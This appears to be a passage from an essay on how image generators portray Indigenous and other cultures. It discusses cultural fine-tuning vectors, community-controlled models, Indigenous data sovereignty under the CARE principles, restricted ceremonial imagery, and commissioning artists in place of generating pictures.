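Malakouti, Ghadiyaram and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Cultural Vectors for Cross-Cultural Generation*, made fine-tuning adjustable. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 separately for 16 countries and stored the difference between each new model and the original, which they call a cultural vector. They can then add back as much of the difference as they want:

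adapted model = original + α × (fine-tuned − original)

If fine-tuning had raised one of the model's internal numbers from 0.5 to 0.9, an α of 0.7 would set it to 0.78. Results generally improved as α increased to about 0.7. Higher values exaggerated the culture more, and at 2 the pictures could become incoherent.

Their training pictures came mostly from other image generators, with 100 per country from three commercial models. GPT-4o gave the results a combined score from 1 to 5 that rewards cultural fit and penalises exaggeration and invented details.

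| Model | Activities covered in training | New activities |
|---|---|---|
| Original Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 3.75 | 3.69 |
| Adapted with generated pictures | 4.46 | 3.82 |
| Adapted with real photographs | 4.13 | 3.68 |

The large gains were on activities that the training pictures covered. On new activities, training on generated pictures improved the score by only 0.13, and training on real photographs didn't improve it. Exaggeration rose slightly in both cases, although it had fallen on the familiar activities. The models seem to have learned particular scenes more than a general idea of life in a country.

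People from ten countries preferred the results of training on generated pictures to those of training on real photographs in 62.1% of comparisons. The study included no hand-picked set like CCUB, so it doesn't show that generated pictures are better training material than pictures chosen by a community. Malakouti and colleagues point out that collecting real photographs automatically can bring in irrelevant ones.

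They also made vectors for countries without training pictures by combining the vectors of countries with similar descriptions. Raters ranked the resulting pictures first for 10 of 11 countries, ahead of those from the original model and from a simpler way of combining vectors. Doing the same for an Indigenous people would be risky, because pictures made with a Māori vector assembled from other Pacific cultures might look better than Stable Diffusion's default and still mix up the peoples they were supposed to distinguish.

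A more accurate style also does not guarantee that the picture makes sense to the people it depicts. *From remembering to shaping* (2026) describes an earlier project on Chinese heritage in which fine-tuning improved the style, but the cultural meaning stayed weak unless the community kept taking part in the design.

### Models that participants control

In the first stage of a project in early 2023, 18 members of Indigenous communities in Argentina, Bolivia, Brazil, Chile and Peru used Midjourney, a commercial image generator, to make pictures of themselves and their cultures. They worked online with researchers and practitioners from Ireland, Latin America and the UK. Rauh, Pitman and De Berduccy (2025) report in *Artificial Intelligence and Indigenous (Self-)Representation* that the participants found the pictures stereotypical and inaccurate about particular peoples, but were enthusiastic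 about how much control they had over their own portrayal while making them.

This complicates the usual practice of judging generators by their finished pictures alone. A participant who has rejected five bad portraits and rewritten the prompt each time has had a say in the result, which the subject of an outsider's photograph often lacks. She would have had no say if she had only seen the same five portraits on a news site.

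The team then built models that run offline on Stable Diffusion. Participants can train their own versions on designs such as textile patterns, facial features and clothing, and some have shown the results in public exhibitions. The same participants helped write the manifesto that the project follows, which calls for self-determination and ethical use of data.

Shared control was awkward in practice. Personal computers are designed for one user with one login, which doesn't suit a group that manages its data together. Participants reach the shared machine over the internet, and connections in their regions can be slow. Some view the pictures on small, often broken phone screens, so they may judge them differently from someone at a large monitor. Rauh and colleagues present the project as work in progress and give no accuracy scores, so it is better evidence of what participants valued than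 of how well the models draw.

*Beyond Bias* (Prasad, Singh and Simmons, 2026) describes a larger project, in India and elsewhere, that gave people similar tools but did not focus on Indigenous communities. In nine workshops, more than 200 participants trained small additions to the image model Flux on their own collections. When asked for Mughal miniature painting, commercial generators tended to return symmetrical palaces and ornate clothes. Participants instead made miniatures of women riding bicycles and protesting in New Delhi. At a workshop in London, participants could also choose whether to let others use their datasets to train future models.

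Both projects still depend on a base model that someone else trained. Prasad and colleagues report that participants often raised this limitation, because nobody outside the companies knows exactly what the commercial models were trained on. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that SCoFT doesn't address the use of people's pictures without consent in Stable Diffusion's original training. They also don't own the copyright to CCUB's pictures, so the dataset contains links to them.

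### The dispute over collecting more pictures

The simplest argument for collecting more data is that a generator can't draw a Diné clinic well if its training data contains hardly any pictures of one. Web collections contain few everyday pictures of Indigenous people with captions that identify them. But Ghosh and colleagues refuse to recommend collecting more data from Indigenous peoples, and call such advice extractivist. They argue that it treats the symptom and ignores how data collection itself has harmed marginalised people. For example, US census figures helped the army round up Japanese Americans in 1942.

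*Whose Knowledge Counts?* (2026), a study with educators in Hawaiʻi, describes the risk that, without community control, researchers or companies can digitise a people's cultural resources, train AI on them and give the community nothing in return. A weaver might have to compete with a generator trained on her own patterns.

The disagreement is largely about who decides, so both sides could accept some collections and reject others. Indigenous data sovereignty addresses this question. *IKTRACE* (2026) describes it as Indigenous peoples' existing right to decide who gathers data about their lands, cultures and knowledge, who may see it and what anyone may do with it. In Canada, First Nations assert a similar right through the OCAP principles (ownership, control, access and possession). The Global Indigenous Data Alliance, an international network, published the CARE principles in 2019. The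 table applies the CARE principles to a hypothetical image model trained on a community's photographs.

| Principle | Meaning | What it could require of an image model |
|---|---|---|
| Collective benefit | The people should gain from the use of their data | The school and clinic use the model free, and the community shares any income |
| Authority to control | The people govern the data | The community can refuse, set conditions and later withdraw its pictures |
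| Responsibility | Those who use the data answer to the people | Developers report who uses the model and for what |
| Ethics | The people's rights and wellbeing come first | Members judge the pictures before release, and harm is a reason to stop |

CARE complements the FAIR principles, under which data should be findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. Those principles favour sharing but don't settle who has the right to share. *Govern the Model, Not Only the Data* (2026) notes that CARE adds collective consent to individual consent. For example, a weaver can agree to the use of her own portrait, but a pattern in it may belong to her family or her whole people.

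By this standard, CCUB was valuable because it let people choose pictures of their own country. But five contributors can't consent on behalf of Nigeria, and the people in pictures found through Google may not know about the project.

Communities also need to keep control of their photographs after they are used for training. A community can attach labels that state its permissions and stay with the files, but these only work if developers respect them. Once a photograph has helped to train a large model, its influence is spread over billions of numbers and developers can't simply delete it. Fine-tuning offers a partial solution. SCoFT left the original model unchanged and stored what it learned in a small separate set of numbers. A community could keep that file on its own machine and delete it if it changed its mind, although this wouldn't remove any copies that others had already taken.

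Some knowledge isn't for public use. Hopi villages in Arizona forbid visitors to photograph, sketch or record. A Hopi community that governed its data might supply pictures of kitchens and offices but withhold every picture of a ceremony. Researchers who tested the resulting model for cultural coverage would count the missing ceremonies as a flaw, although the community had intended the gap. The model could still invent a ceremony when a user asked for one, so it would also need an instruction to decline such requests, preferably with an honest explanation.

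An inaccurate image of a restricted ceremony misrepresents it, but an accurate one can be worse because it shows outsiders what the community chose not to show them. None of the accuracy scores above measures whether a community wants a subject shown.

### Commissioning an artist or making no picture

For many published pictures, hiring an Indigenous artist or photographer avoids most of these difficulties. The artist gets paid, can ask the people concerned, and can take responsibility for the result. Patrick DesJarlait could give the Land O'Lakes woman Ojibwe floral designs and a particular stretch of Red Lake because he knew both, whereas a prompt writer would have had to know to ask for them. People still disagreed about the image later.

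Some artists don't want to take part in AI projects on any terms, and asking them to opt out after their work has been used doesn't address their objection. Queer artists interviewed for *I Just Don't Want My Work Being Fed Into The AI Blender* (2026) objected that developers had trained on art without asking. One thought a model trained with consent would be more ethical, while another didn't trust developers to respect an opt-out. An Indigenous community that has watched companies sell invented versions of its art has at least as much reason to doubt that developers would respect one, though the artists interviewed weren't speaking for Indigenous communities.

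Cost is the main argument against commissioning artists. A textbook publisher can afford to commission 12 illustrations, or to license photographs of people who agreed to appear, but a pupil who wants a picture for tomorrow's homework can't. Nor could any group of artists supply the billions of pictures that people now generate each week. Improving the generators is therefore still worthwhile for everyday use, even if publishers stop using them to depict Indigenous peoples.

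A publisher that commissions an artist should check that the artist has the right to depict the subject. In many Aboriginal communities, only certain people may paint a particular ancestral story, so being Aboriginal doesn't by itself give an artist that right.
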